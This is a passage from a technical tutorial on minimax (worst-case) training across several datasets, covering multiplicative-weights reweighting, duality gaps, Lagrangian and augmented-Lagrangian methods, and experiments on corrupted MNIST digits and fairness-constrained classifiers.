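The compromise has the lowest worst-case loss of any single model, 0.6, but an exact oracle never returns it. If w is the weight on clean digits, the clean specialist has a weighted loss of 1 − w and the noise specialist has a weighted loss of w. At least one of these is always 0.5 or less, while the compromise has a weighted loss of 0.6 whatever the weights are.

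The algorithm therefore alternates between the specialists. If it starts with the clean specialist, the weight moves towards noisy digits and the oracle returns the noise specialist, which makes the two totals equal again. After any even number of rounds, each specialist makes up half of the stored models, and a model drawn at random from them has an expected loss of 0.5 on both kinds of digit. This is lower than the 0.6 of the best single model. The improvement is expected, because Chen and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds when τ is replaced by the lowest worst-case expected loss of any randomised model.

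When the trainer can randomise over models, it no longer matters who chooses first. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem, and Freund and Schapire give a short proof based on multiplicative weights. In the three-model example, the trainer can hold the expected loss to 0.5 by tossing a coin, and the opponent can force 0.5 by weighting the two datasets equally. If the trainer must commit to one model, the value rises to 0.6.

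A specialist has to be drawn again for every prediction. Keeping the first one drawn gives a worst-case loss of 1, whichever it is. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) extends this to k distributions. Each distribution produces a single input, and each of k classifiers gets exactly one input wrong, a different one for each classifier. Drawing a new classifier for each prediction gives an error of 1/k on every distribution, but any fixed classifier has an error of 1 on one of them. With k = 10, the worst-case error is 10% with repeated draws and 100% with a fixed classifier.

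A randomised model that makes a fresh draw each time can give the same image two different answers. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, wants to rule this out for medical predictions, where the same patient should always get the same result. Storing T models is a smaller problem, because a linear program can reduce the mixture to a few models.

### Finding a single model can be intractable

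Chen and colleagues prove that finding the compromise directly is NP-hard in general, even with an exact oracle, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof encodes *set packing*, the problem of deciding whether a given collection of sets, whose members come from m elements, contains k pairwise disjoint sets. This problem is known to be hard even when k is less than m/4.

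The encoding has one loss for each element, and a solution consists of exactly k items. An item's contributions to the m losses are fixed, and the contributions of the chosen items add up. There are two kinds of item:

- A *set item* stands for one of the given sets. It adds 2/m to the loss of each element in the set and 1/(km) to every other loss.
- A *decoy* belongs to one element. It adds 1/k to that element's loss and nothing to the others. Every element has k decoys.

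Given weights on the m losses, the oracle finds the element with the smallest weight, which is at most 1/m, and returns that element's k decoys. Each decoy adds at most 1/(km) to the weighted loss, while every set item adds at least 1/(km), so no other choice gives a lower weighted loss. Because the oracle can answer every query without using the sets, calling it can't help solve the packing problem.

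Now suppose that k disjoint sets exist. Choosing their items puts each element in at most one chosen set, so no loss exceeds 2/m + (k − 1)/(km), which is less than 3/m. If there are no k disjoint sets, every solution either includes a decoy, and then some loss is at least 1/k > 4/m, or includes two overlapping sets, and then the loss of a shared element is at least 4/m. An algorithm that could always get within 1/m of τ would therefore reveal whether the packing exists. (The theorem is worded with k/m, but the argument supports 1/m.)

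With m = 12 and k = 2, a packing has a worst-case loss of at most 0.208. If no packing exists, every single solution has a worst-case loss of at least 0.333. Picking an element at random and taking its two decoys gives an expected loss of 1/12 ≈ 0.083 on every element. This randomised solution is better than any single solution and is trivial to find.

That construction involves choosing items, which is quite different from classifying images. Larsen and colleagues prove a hardness result for classifiers, with the error rate as the loss. They take n inputs and n subsets of them. Each subset gives two distributions over its inputs, one with every label +1 and the other with every label −1. A classifier that answers +1 on a share q of the subset has error rates of 1 − q and q, so its worst error over all the distributions is ½ only if it splits every subset exactly in half. Deciding whether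 such a split exists is NP-hard, even with a guarantee that, if none exists, every labelling is far from an even split on some subset. Labelling each input by a fair coin toss gives an expected error of ½ on every distribution and requires no computation.

This also rules out majority voting among the T models as a general remedy, because it would then solve the splitting problem efficiently. Voting does fix the example above with k classifiers when k is at least three, since only one of them is wrong on any input.

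The proof depends on distributions that disagree about the correct label of the same input. Larsen and colleagues show how to turn a randomised classifier into a fixed one efficiently when the distributions agree about labels and the set of possible inputs is finite. The fixed classifier uses the majority label for inputs that are frequent in the samples and have a clear majority. For every other input, it picks one of the T models at random and always uses that model for that input, with a hash function in place of a stored table. Since none of these other inputs has much influence on the error rate, the choices that raise the error and those that lower it nearly cancel out on every distribution.

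Corrupted digits come close to meeting this condition, because a corruption doesn't change the correct answer. The condition fails only where different corruptions can make different digits look the same, for example if a shrunken 7 is identical to a noisy 1. Okoroafor fixes the random choices in a similar way for *multi-group learning*, where one predictor has to do nearly as well on every group as the best classifier for that group. This method requires that a computer can put the inputs in order.

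A cruder remedy is to keep only the best of the T solutions. Chen and colleagues measured how much worst-case performance this loses in another application, choosing a few people in a social network so that a message from them reaches as many others as possible. The network was uncertain, so the goal was to maximise reach in the worst of several versions of it. For a known mixture of versions, a simple greedy method has a proven approximation factor of 1 − 1/e, which means it achieves at least 63% of the best value. After 200 rounds, the best single solution had 99.5% of the randomised solution's worst-case reach in one experiment on Wikipedia's voting network and 85.5% in another. On an artificial network of 100 people, it had 50.9%. Checking the individual solutions takes very little computation, but there is no guarantee that any of them is good.

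### Averaging the predictions

For most classifiers, there is a simpler way to get back to one model. Chen and colleagues show that if the loss is convex in the prediction, the T models can be replaced by an *ensemble* that averages their predictions. Convexity means that the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses. This holds for every example, and therefore for every component loss, so the ensemble has the same guarantee.

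If one model gives the correct digit for an image a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their cross-entropy losses are 0.105 and 2.303. Choosing one of the models at random gives an expected loss of 1.204, whereas averaging their predictions gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693.

Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex in the prediction. The error rate isn't, so this result doesn't contradict the hardness proof of Larsen and colleagues. Averaging the networks' parameters instead of their outputs has no such guarantee, since the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters. In the running example the loss is convex in θ, so averaging the three values works. It gives θ ≈ 0.689 and a worst-case loss of 0.475, slightly below the 0.477 of the random draw.

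The ensemble may lie outside the class of models the oracle searches. For neural networks, it is equivalent to one wider network with an extra averaging layer. Each prediction requires running all T networks, whereas the randomised model runs only one.

### The experiment on corrupted digits

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. Their network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Each call to the oracle trained it on 500 batches of 100 images, slightly less than one pass through the data. They used four sets of corruptions, each with four members including the clean images:

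- Background adds a light grey tint, a gradient or a checkerboard behind the digit.
- Shrink reduces the digit by 25% horizontally, vertically or both.
- Pixel adds random noise to each pixel, drawn from −0.15 to −0.05, from −0.05 to 0.05 or from 0.05 to 0.15.
- Mixed takes one corruption from each of the other sets.

The oracle has two versions. The Hybrid method corrupts each training image once, choosing corruption i with probability w_i. The Composite method applies all four corruptions to every image in a batch and weights the four losses by w. Both are meant to minimise the same weighted loss, but Composite processes four times as many images per step and removes the randomness in which corruption each image gets.

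The three baselines also produced 50 networks each. The first trained on a single corruption, and the table gives the best of the four choices. The second switched to a different corruption each round. The third, the uniform mixture, was the Hybrid method with the weights fixed at ¼. The figures are worst-case cross-entropy after 50 rounds, averaged over ten runs. Except in the last row, they are expected losses for one network drawn from the 50.

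| Method | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Alternating single corruptions | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Uniform mixture | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Hybrid | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Composite | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Composite, ensemble of 50 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Uniform guessing has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Networks trained on one corruption at a time did much worse than this on three of the four sets, which means they gave confident wrong answers. On the Background set, the network trained on the uniform mixture had a loss of 2.06 on its worst corruption, only a little better than guessing.

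Hybrid and the uniform mixture differ only in whether the weights change, so comparing them is the best test of reweighting. Reweighting lowered the worst-case loss by 33% on Background, 15% on Shrink and 7% on Mixed. On Pixel it made almost no difference (1.30 to 1.29), presumably because weak noise creates little conflict between the datasets.

The further gain from Composite is harder to interpret, because some or all of it may come from the extra images per step. It accounts for about half of the total improvement from 1.46 to 1.25 on the Mixed set, and for most of the improvement on Pixel. A Composite run with fixed equal weights would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra images, but the experiment didn't include one.

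The ensemble results have a similar gap, because Chen and colleagues give ensemble losses only for Composite. Averaging its 50 networks cut the worst-case loss on Background from 1.31 to 0.34, a far larger drop than any change in the weights produced. Averaging would also have helped the 50 networks of the uniform-mixture baseline, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage from reweighting remains in an ensemble, the form most people would use.

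They also raised the step size η from the theorem's value, about 0.12 for four corruptions and 50 rounds, to about 0.56. This lowered the worst-case loss for both methods. The weights settled at nearly the same values in every run, but sooner with the larger step. This agrees with the running example, where η = 1 came close to the solution in three rounds. Once the weights had settled, further rounds added little.

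The experiment uses a small network on MNIST, which leaves open how well the method would work for larger models. Fifty training runs take little compute at this size but could take too much for a large model. A network with one hidden layer, trained for less than one pass over the data, has to give up some performance on one corruption to improve on another. A larger network trained for longer might drive all four training losses close to zero, and reweighting the datasets would then have almost no effect. The paper also reports cross-entropy but not error rates for the digits, so part of the improvement could come from the network being less overconfident on images it still misclassifies.

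## Rewriting the maximum as a constrained problem with a slack variable

Training in rounds splits the minimax problem into many weighted ones. It is also possible to keep a single problem and remove the maximum by adding one variable. Let ξ be a number that has to be at least as large as every component loss, and make it as small as possible:

minimise ξ over θ and ξ

subject to L_i(θ) ≤ ξ for i = 1, …, m

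ξ is the *slack variable*. To see that nothing has changed, fix a model θ. The allowed values of ξ are those at or above every L_i(θ), and the smallest of them is max over i of L_i(θ). Minimising over ξ first therefore leaves exactly the minimax problem. Gower, Blondel and colleagues (2022), in *Cutting Some Slack for SGD with Adaptive Polyak Stepsizes*, give the same argument for losses on single training examples. It needs neither convexity nor smoothness, and it still works after subtracting a floor or target r_i from each loss.

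The constrained form removes the kinks of the worst-case loss, since the functions L_i(θ) − ξ are as smooth as the component losses.

The textbook name for this is the *epigraph form*. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) use it under that name for adversarial training in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*. The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. In the running example (L₁ = θ² and L₂ = 3(1 − θ)²), the epigraph of the maximum is the region on or above both curves, and its lowest point is at θ ≈ 0.634 and ξ ≈ 0.402. All the datasets share one ξ. Giving each dataset its own slack, as a soft-margin support vector machine does for each training example, allows individual violations with a penalty and gives a different objective.

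### Why the multipliers are dataset weights

The standard way to handle constraints is to put a price λ_i ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*, on violating each one. Adding the priced violations to the objective gives the *Lagrangian*:

ξ + Σ_i λ_i · (L_i(θ) − ξ) = ξ · (1 − Σ_i λ_i) + Σ_i λ_i · L_i(θ)

The trainer minimises this over θ and ξ, and an opponent maximises it over the multipliers. If the trainer violates a constraint, the opponent can raise that constraint's multiplier without limit, so the trainer has to satisfy every constraint.

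On the right-hand side, ξ appears only in the first term. If the multipliers sum to less than one, the trainer can make the Lagrangian as low as it likes by lowering ξ, and if they sum to more than one, by raising ξ. The opponent can prevent both only by choosing multipliers that sum to one. The first term then vanishes, leaving the weighted loss Σ_i λ_i · L_i(θ). The multipliers are the dataset weights, and the game is the one Chen and colleagues play in rounds.

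The running example has two losses, so its optimality conditions can be solved by hand:

- The multipliers sum to one, so λ₁ + λ₂ = 1.
- The slope of the weighted loss is zero, so 2θ · λ₁ = 6(1 − θ) · λ₂.
- For each i, either λ_i = 0 or L_i(θ) = ξ.

If λ₁ were zero, the second condition would give θ = 1, where L₁ is 1 and L₂ is 0, so the first constraint would fail. If λ₂ were zero, the best model in the allowed range would be θ = 0.5, where L₂ is the larger loss, so the second constraint would fail. Both multipliers are therefore positive and both constraints are tight, which gives θ² = 3(1 − θ)² = ξ and the solution already known. The second condition then yields λ₁ ≈ 0.634 and λ₂ ≈ 0.366. λ₁ equals θ only by coincidence in this example. The multiplicative updates were approaching the same weights, with w₁ at 0.624 in the third round.

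A third dataset with L₃(θ) = (θ − 0.5)² would have a loss of 0.018 at the solution, far below ξ, so its multiplier would be zero and it would have no weight in training. When the losses are convex, deleting such a dataset leaves the solution unchanged. But nobody knows in advance which datasets will have slack, and during training the loss on a dataset with no weight can rise until its constraint becomes tight again.

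A multiplier also measures how fast the best ξ falls as its constraint is relaxed. If L₁ may exceed ξ by 0.01, the best ξ falls from 0.4019 to 0.3956, a drop of 0.0063, or 0.634 times the allowance. Someone who can improve only one dataset can use the multipliers to see which improvement would lower the worst-case loss most.

### Gradient steps, bisection and quadratic models

The simplest solution method takes small steps in all the variables. Esfandiari and colleagues do this with a single multiplier, because their one constraint bounds the total loss over all training examples. With a separate multiplier for each component loss, the updates become:

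λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η · (L_i(θ) − ξ))

ξ ← ξ − η · (1 − Σ_i λ_i)

θ ← θ − η · Σ_i λ_i · ∇L_i(θ)

A multiplier rises while its loss exceeds ξ. ξ falls while the multipliers sum to less than one, and a lower ξ makes more losses exceed it, which pushes the multipliers up again. This feedback is delayed, so ξ tends to overshoot. In the running example, we start at θ = 0.75, ξ = 0.5625 and equal multipliers, use a step size of 0.5, and update the multipliers first in each round. After four rounds ξ has fallen to 0.232, far below the attainable 0.402. It starts to rise only in the fifth round, when the multipliers sum to more than one. Over these rounds θ swings between 0.59 and 0.76. Smaller steps reduce the swings. Keeping the multipliers on the simplex removes ξ from the updates.

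Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, mention bisection search as another route. The search picks a level u and checks whether any model has all its component losses at or below u. If so, the minimax value τ is at most u, and otherwise it is higher. In the running example, the even pool gives a starting interval from 0.375 to 0.5625, because its weighted loss is a lower bound on τ and its worst-case loss is an upper bound.

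| Level u | L₁ ≤ u requires | L₂ ≤ u requires | Possible? | Interval left for τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.469 | θ ≤ 0.685 | θ ≥ 0.605 | yes | 0.375 to 0.469 |
| 0.422 | θ ≤ 0.650 | θ ≥ 0.625 | yes | 0.375 to 0.422 |
| 0.398 | θ ≤ 0.631 | θ ≥ 0.636 | no | 0.398 to 0.422 |
| 0.410 | θ ≤ 0.640 | θ ≥ 0.630 | yes | 0.398 to 0.410 |

Ten checks shrink the interval by a factor of about a thousand. For a neural network, one could check a level u by minimising Σ_i max(0, L_i(θ) − u)², which is zero exactly when the model meets the level on every dataset. If training stops above zero, either no such model exists or training failed to find it. A weighted loss can sometimes show that no such model exists, which is the case if its lowest possible value is above u for some choice of weights. Each check also requires a training run, although it can start from the previous model.

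*Sequential quadratic programming* replaces each loss in the constraints with its tangent and adds a quadratic term for the curvature. It solves this simpler problem exactly, then repeats from the new point. At θ = 0.75, the tangents of the two losses are 0.5625 + 1.5d and 0.1875 − 1.5d, where d is the change in θ. They cross at d = −0.125, so the first step gives θ = 0.625. The second gives 0.63393, and the exact solution is 0.63397.

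*Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) rules out these fast methods for neural networks because they compute and store a Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. The digit network with 1,024 hidden units has about 814,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 660 billion entries. Gower and colleagues keep the tangents but drop the Hessian. They pick one loss at random, replace it with its tangent, and balance keeping ξ small against keeping the change in the model small. The solution is an ordinary gradient step with an automatically chosen length. They use it to set step sizes in ordinary training, with one constraint per training example.

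### When no weighting selects the minimax solution

If the component losses are convex in θ, the opponent can choose weights for which the lowest weighted loss equals τ. Without convexity, the highest value the opponent can reach this way may be less than τ, and the difference is the *duality gap*. In the previous section's example with two specialists and a compromise, the gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

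Smooth losses can have a gap too. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. Their main example is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. Both functions are concave on this interval, so any fixed weighted sum of them is lowest at an endpoint, but the constrained solution lies in the interior.

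The same two functions give a minimax problem when used as the losses L₁ = sin x and L₂ = cos x. The minimax solution is x = π/4 ≈ 0.785, where both losses are 0.707. A weighted loss w · sin x + (1 − w) · cos x is lowest at x = 0 or x = π/2, where its value is at most 0.5. The gap from the minimax value is therefore at least 0.207, which equal weights attain. The optimality conditions give multipliers of ½ and ½ at π/4, but the loss with those weights is highest there, so gradient descent on x moves away from the solution.

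We can plot each model as a point whose coordinates are its two component losses. Minimising a weighted loss then amounts to moving a straight line away from the origin until it first touches a point. The line never touches first a model that lies on the far side of the straight line joining two others. In the sine and cosine example, the points form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so minimising a weighted loss can find only the two models at its ends. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that training with multipliers may never converge in such cases and may instead oscillate between different solutions.

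Bisection with a direct check finds the solution, because some x meets a level of 0.71 and none meets 0.70. Weighted losses don't help with the check, because they can rule out only levels below 0.5. A tangent step also works. From x = 0.5, the two tangents cross at x ≈ 0.793.

The *augmented Lagrangian* is cheaper than either for large models. It adds a quadratic penalty with coefficient c > 0 on violations, and the effect on a gradient step is to replace each multiplier by

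max(0, λ_i + c · (L_i(θ) − ξ))

The weight now responds immediately to the current loss. If the model drifts towards one end of the quarter circle, the other loss rises above ξ, its weight grows, and the next step moves the model back. In the example, with multipliers of ½, c = 1 and the best ξ for each x, the augmented Lagrangian is 0.75 at the ends and 0.707 at the minimax solution, π/4, which is the lowest point of the whole interval. By the second-derivative test, any c above 0.707 makes the minimax solution at least a local minimum.

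In deep learning, practitioners more often leave the Lagrangian alone and change how the multipliers move. Write v_i = L_i(θ) − ξ for the current violation and v_i′ for the previous one. *PI control*, a name from engineering for feedback that uses both the size of an error and its accumulated past, updates the multiplier by

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η · v_i + ω · (v_i − v_i′))

The last term pushes the multiplier down when the violation is falling, before the loss overshoots in the other direction. For example, if η = 0.1, ω = 0.5 and the violation has just dropped from 0.20 to 0.10, the plain rule would raise the multiplier by 0.01, whereas this one lowers it by 0.04.

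*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that the two remedies are closely related. When ω = c, they converge to the same solutions. Under standard regularity conditions, with a large enough ω and small enough steps, both methods converge to any strict local solution of the constrained problem when started near it, and they converge nowhere else. Plain gradient steps lack this property. Too large an ω makes the problem badly conditioned and slows convergence. The right value depends on the unknown solution, so ω has to be tuned. The result assumes a single gradient step on the model between multiplier updates. With several steps, all but the first minimise the ordinary Lagrangian again, so Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented version in that case.

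In the original sine and cosine problem, plain gradient steps don't converge, but Ramirez and colleagues recovered the constrained solution with PI updates at every limit they tried, from ε = 0.1 to 0.8.

These results are local, so a method may converge to a nearby solution and miss the best one, and the NP-hardness result of Chen and colleagues still applies. The theory also assumes exact losses, whereas training estimates them from small batches. *humancompatible.train* (2025) notes that the augmented Lagrangian has no convergence guarantee when both the objective and the constraints are noisy and non-convex. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found no algorithm with such a guarantee under assumptions realistic for neural networks.

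### Shrinking a mixture to a few models

Someone who can accept a randomised model doesn't have to close the gap, because a mixture of the two specialists already has a worst expected loss of 0.5. The remaining inconvenience is that training in rounds produces T models. Cotter and colleagues remove most of them with a linear program. Measure every component loss of every saved model θ_t, and then choose the probability p_t of drawing each one:

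minimise ξ over p and ξ

subject to Σ_t p_t · L_i(θ_t) ≤ ξ for i = 1, …, m

with p_t ≥ 0 and Σ_t p_t = 1

This has the same slack-variable form, with probabilities in place of model parameters. The measured losses are fixed numbers, so the objective and constraints are linear, and a standard solver finds the exact optimum without further training. Drawing uniformly from all T models is one of the options, so the optimum is at least as good as uniform drawing on the data used to measure the losses.

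It also uses very few models. A linear program has an optimum at a vertex, where at least as many constraints are tight as there are unknowns, which here is T + 1. One of the tight constraints is that the probabilities sum to one, and at most m are loss constraints, so at least T − m of the probabilities p_t must be zero. This leaves at most m models with positive probability. Cotter and colleagues state the limit as m + 1, which the same count gives for problems with a separate objective and m constraints. For four corruptions, these limits mean keeping at most four or five of 100 saved networks.

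In the running example, the three rounds gave θ = 0.750, 0.673 and 0.643. L₁ is the larger loss for all three models, so mixing can't help, and the program puts all its weight on the third model. The worst expected loss falls from 0.477 to 0.414. If training had also saved a model with θ = 0.6, for which L₂ is the larger loss, the program would assign it a probability of about 21% and the third model the rest, for a worst expected loss of 0.402.

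Cotter and colleagues prove a guarantee for the whole procedure, assuming a training oracle whose error is at most a fixed amount, instead of the multiplicative factor α that Chen and colleagues use. In practice, they replace the oracle with ordinary gradient training and save a model at regular intervals. The guarantee no longer holds, but the linear program needs only a few good models among the candidates.

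### Error rates and proxy constraints

People usually care more about the error rate than the cross-entropy loss, and the dataset with the highest loss may not have the highest error rate. Suppose a few very confident mistakes give a classifier a loss of 0.40 on shrunken digits, where its error rate is 5%, while on noisy digits its loss is 0.30 and its error rate is 10%. Multipliers based on the loss will shift weight to the shrunken digits, even though the classifier misclassifies noisy digits twice as often.

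The error rate can't simply replace the loss in training, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves every predicted digit the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But only the update of θ needs a gradient. The update of λ_i needs only the value of the i-th constraint, which can be found by counting errors. Cotter and colleagues therefore update θ using a smooth upper bound on each error rate, called a *proxy constraint*, and update the multipliers using the true error rates. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is such a bound, because the correct class of a misclassified image has a probability of at most ½.

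The proof from the previous section also works for the minimax problem, with one extra step. The opponent's totals now record error rates scaled between 0 and 1, and the oracle minimises the weighted proxy. In each round the weighted error rate is at most the weighted proxy, which is at most α times the proxy's own minimax value. The worst expected error rate of the randomised model is therefore at most that amount plus √(2 ln m / T). The weakness of this bound is that it depends on the best achievable proxy value, which may be several times the best achievable error rate. Problems with a separate objective need a more elaborate rule for the multipliers, which Cotter and colleagues supply, because the trainer and the opponent are then no longer playing a zero-sum game.

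Their evidence that proxies help comes from a fairness problem. They trained linear classifiers on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Among people who do, the rate of correct predictions for each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. An unconstrained classifier had a test error of 14.2%, but its rate was only 81.6% of the overall rate for Black people and 89.5% for women. Using a smooth bound for both players raised these ratios to 111% and 106%, well above the requirement, and increased the error to 15.5%. Using proxies only for the trainer gave ratios of 94.9% and 94.4% with an error of 14.2%. These ratios are slightly below the limit, although the classifier met it on the training data.

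### The test on corrupted digits

Cotter and colleagues also tried the slack-variable form on the corrupted digits of Chen and colleagues, with cross-entropy losses and no proxies. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on 50,000 batches of 100 images, 100 times as many batches as Chen and colleagues used in one oracle call, and saved it every 500 batches, which gave 100 models. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of network on the four datasets pooled. For both runs, they measured the error of a model drawn at random from the 100 saved. They then compared the last model of the pooled run with the single model that the linear program chose from the constrained run, though the program could have chosen a mixture of several.

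| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Highest training error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training, random draw | 2.58% | 2.66% | 2.01% | 2.52% | 1.45% |
| Pooled training, last model | 1.77% | 1.92% | 1.77% | 1.75% | 0.40% |
| Constrained training, random draw | 2.04% | 2.15% | 1.96% | 2.04% | 0.70% |
| Constrained training, chosen model | 1.66% | 1.67% | 1.63% | 1.62% | 0.01% |

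The first four columns of figures are test errors. The worst test error falls from 1.92% for the last pooled model to 1.67% for the chosen one, a relative reduction of 13%, or 25 fewer errors per 10,000 images. Cotter and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, so it's hard to say how much of the reduction is luck.

Some of the gain over the pooled baseline may come from choosing among saved models rather than from the constraints. The linear program picked the best of 100 models by their training losses, while the pooled baseline used its last one. Running the same program on the 100 pooled models would have settled this, as would reporting the last model of the constrained run, but the comparison includes neither.

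When the model from each run is drawn at random instead of chosen, the worst error falls from 2.66% to 2.15%, a drop of 19%. This is better evidence that the constraints help, but a random draw often picks an early model, so the difference partly reflects how quickly each run learned.

The errors fell on all four sets, and the mean over the sets went from 1.80% to 1.65%. The chosen model makes almost no training errors, so there is hardly any trade-off between the four datasets at that point. The pooled run ended with 0.40% training errors on its hardest set, compared with 0.08% or less on the others. The multipliers may have helped by directing more training to the set that was lagging behind, rather than by sacrificing one dataset for another.

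### When the last model is good enough

The program's choice of a single network suggests that the gap was small in this case, and theory gives reasons to expect a small gap for large networks. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* that, under mild conditions, the duality gap is zero when the search covers all functions instead of one network's parameter settings. The remaining gap comes from the network's limited ability to represent functions and from the finite sample.

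When the losses are convex in the prediction, a larger network can narrow the gap in worst-case loss between the best single model and the best randomised model. Let d be the worst expected loss of the best randomised model, which is also the most the opponent can force by weighting the losses. Averaging the predictions of the models in that mixture gives an ensemble whose component losses are all at most d. Suppose the class contains a single network whose predictions differ from the ensemble's by at most ν, and that a difference of this size changes each loss by at most M · ν. Then that network's worst-case loss is at most d + M · ν, so the gap is at most M · ν. A larger network can imitate the ensemble more closely, which reduces ν. The three-model example has a gap because the class contains nothing close to the average of the two specialists.

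A small gap still doesn't guarantee that the last model of a training run is good. At the best weights, several models can have nearly the same weighted loss, and some of them may do badly on one dataset. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) shows that every model with the lowest weighted loss at the best weights has constraint values close to those of the ideal function. The difference is at most proportional to √ν, with a factor that grows when the constraints are hard to satisfy. The theorem requires an objective that is strongly convex in the predictions, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The plain slack-variable form doesn't qualify, because its objective ξ depends on the predictions only through the constraints. Minimising an average squared loss subject to a fixed cap on each component loss can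 meet this condition.

Elenter and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. The constraints required the prediction to stay nearly the same when the recorded gender or race changed. Once accuracy had levelled off, the model violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations they show, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would probably have given a model that violated a constraint. But the violations were small. The last model and one drawn at random from the saved models had similar accuracy and violations. With a richer model class, the last model's violations shrank by up to a factor of ten.

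This is moderately encouraging for minimax training, because exceeding ξ by a small amount only means a slightly higher worst-case loss, whereas a fairness limit may be a legal requirement. Saving models during training and checking their component losses adds little overhead and protects against stopping when the worst-case loss happens to be high.

### Software for constrained training

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) describe *Cooper*, a PyTorch library that saves users from programming the multipliers themselves. It is modelled on TFCO, a TensorFlow library that is no longer actively maintained. The user supplies a function that returns the objective and the constraint violations for a batch of data, and Cooper updates the parameters and the multipliers. For minimax training, ξ becomes one more trainable parameter, the objective is ξ, and the violations are the m differences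 L_i(θ) − ξ. The library offers plain gradient steps, the augmented Lagrangian, PI updates and proxy constraints, so users can easily switch between them when training oscillates.

Updating the multipliers adds little computation, because each update takes a few arithmetic operations and the value of its constraint is already available. Ramirez and colleagues measured about 5% more time per run than with fixed penalties on a small classification task, and under 2% more when training a network with few non-zero parameters. In minimax training, evaluating all m losses at every step takes more computation than updating the multipliers, but any method that compares the datasets has to do this in some form.

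Tuning the multiplier's step size was also easier than tuning fixed weights in their classification task, which required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 step sizes and used the same 20 values as fixed penalty weights. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the model to within one percentage point of the target, but none of the fixed weights did. They also note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the model can't satisfy the constraint. In the slack-variable form, ξ can always rise enough to satisfy the constraints, so this warning sign applies only when the designer fixes ξ in advance, as in a bisection check.

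*humancompatible.train* is a second PyTorch library, still under development, with algorithms designed for constraints estimated from random batches. Neither library is necessary for the pure minimax problem. Gallego-Posada and colleagues recommend a specialised algorithm where one exists, and multiplicative weights on the simplex work without ξ. A general library is more useful when the minimax problem has further requirements, such as a limit on the model's size or on its error rate for clean images.

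## Training the model and the dataset weights in a single run

The multiplicative-weights rule uses only the current losses, so it can update the dataset weights after every batch during a single training run. *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* (Qian et al.) took this approach, which has become the usual one for neural networks.

A single run saves time mainly by not retraining the model in each round, but it also avoids a full pass over the data at the end of each round to measure the losses. Qian and colleagues compared their single run of 5,000 steps with a shortened version of the method of Chen and colleagues, in which 100 gradient steps replace each full training run. Fifty of these rounds also make 5,000 steps, but they took nearly three times as long because of the extra passes over the data.

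### The loop

The single run alternates descent on the model with ascent on the weights:

```
w_i ← 1/m for every dataset i
repeat T times:
    for every dataset i:
        draw a batch from dataset i
        l_i ← mean loss of the model on that batch
    θ ← θ − η_θ · Σ_i w_i · ∇l_i
    w_i ← w_i · exp(η_w · l_i) for every i
    divide every w_i by the sum of all the weights
```

The model and the weights have separate step sizes, η_θ and η_w, and both updates use the losses from before the step. In the running example (L₁ = θ² and L₂ = 3(1 − θ)²), with exact losses, equal weights, θ = 0.75 and both step sizes at 0.1, the two gradients cancel, so the first step doesn't change θ. But L₁ is the higher loss, so the first step raises w₁ to 0.509, and the second step moves θ to 0.747. As the weights continue to change, θ moves towards the minimax solution at 0.634.

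The extra computation is small. Sagawa and colleagues found that their version differed from ordinary training by less than 5% in running time for the same number of passes over the data, because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time in both.

### Why not train on the worst batch?

Batch losses are noisy, which causes problems for the seemingly simpler method of dropping the weights and taking each step on the highest of the m batch losses. Suppose dataset A has a true loss of 0.40 and every batch from it gives exactly 0.40. Dataset B has a true loss of 0.38, but its batches give 0.28 or 0.48 with equal probability. The larger of the two batch losses is then 0.48 half the time and 0.40 otherwise. Its mean is 0.44, which overestimates the true maximum of 0.40. The method also trains on B in half of the steps, although A has the higher true loss.

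The mean of a maximum is always at least the maximum of the means, so on average the largest batch loss is never below the largest true loss. This bias grows with the number of datasets. If every dataset has a true loss of 0.40 and a batch loss of either 0.30 or 0.50, the largest batch loss averages 0.45 with two datasets and 0.4875 with four. Larger batches reduce the bias but don't remove it.

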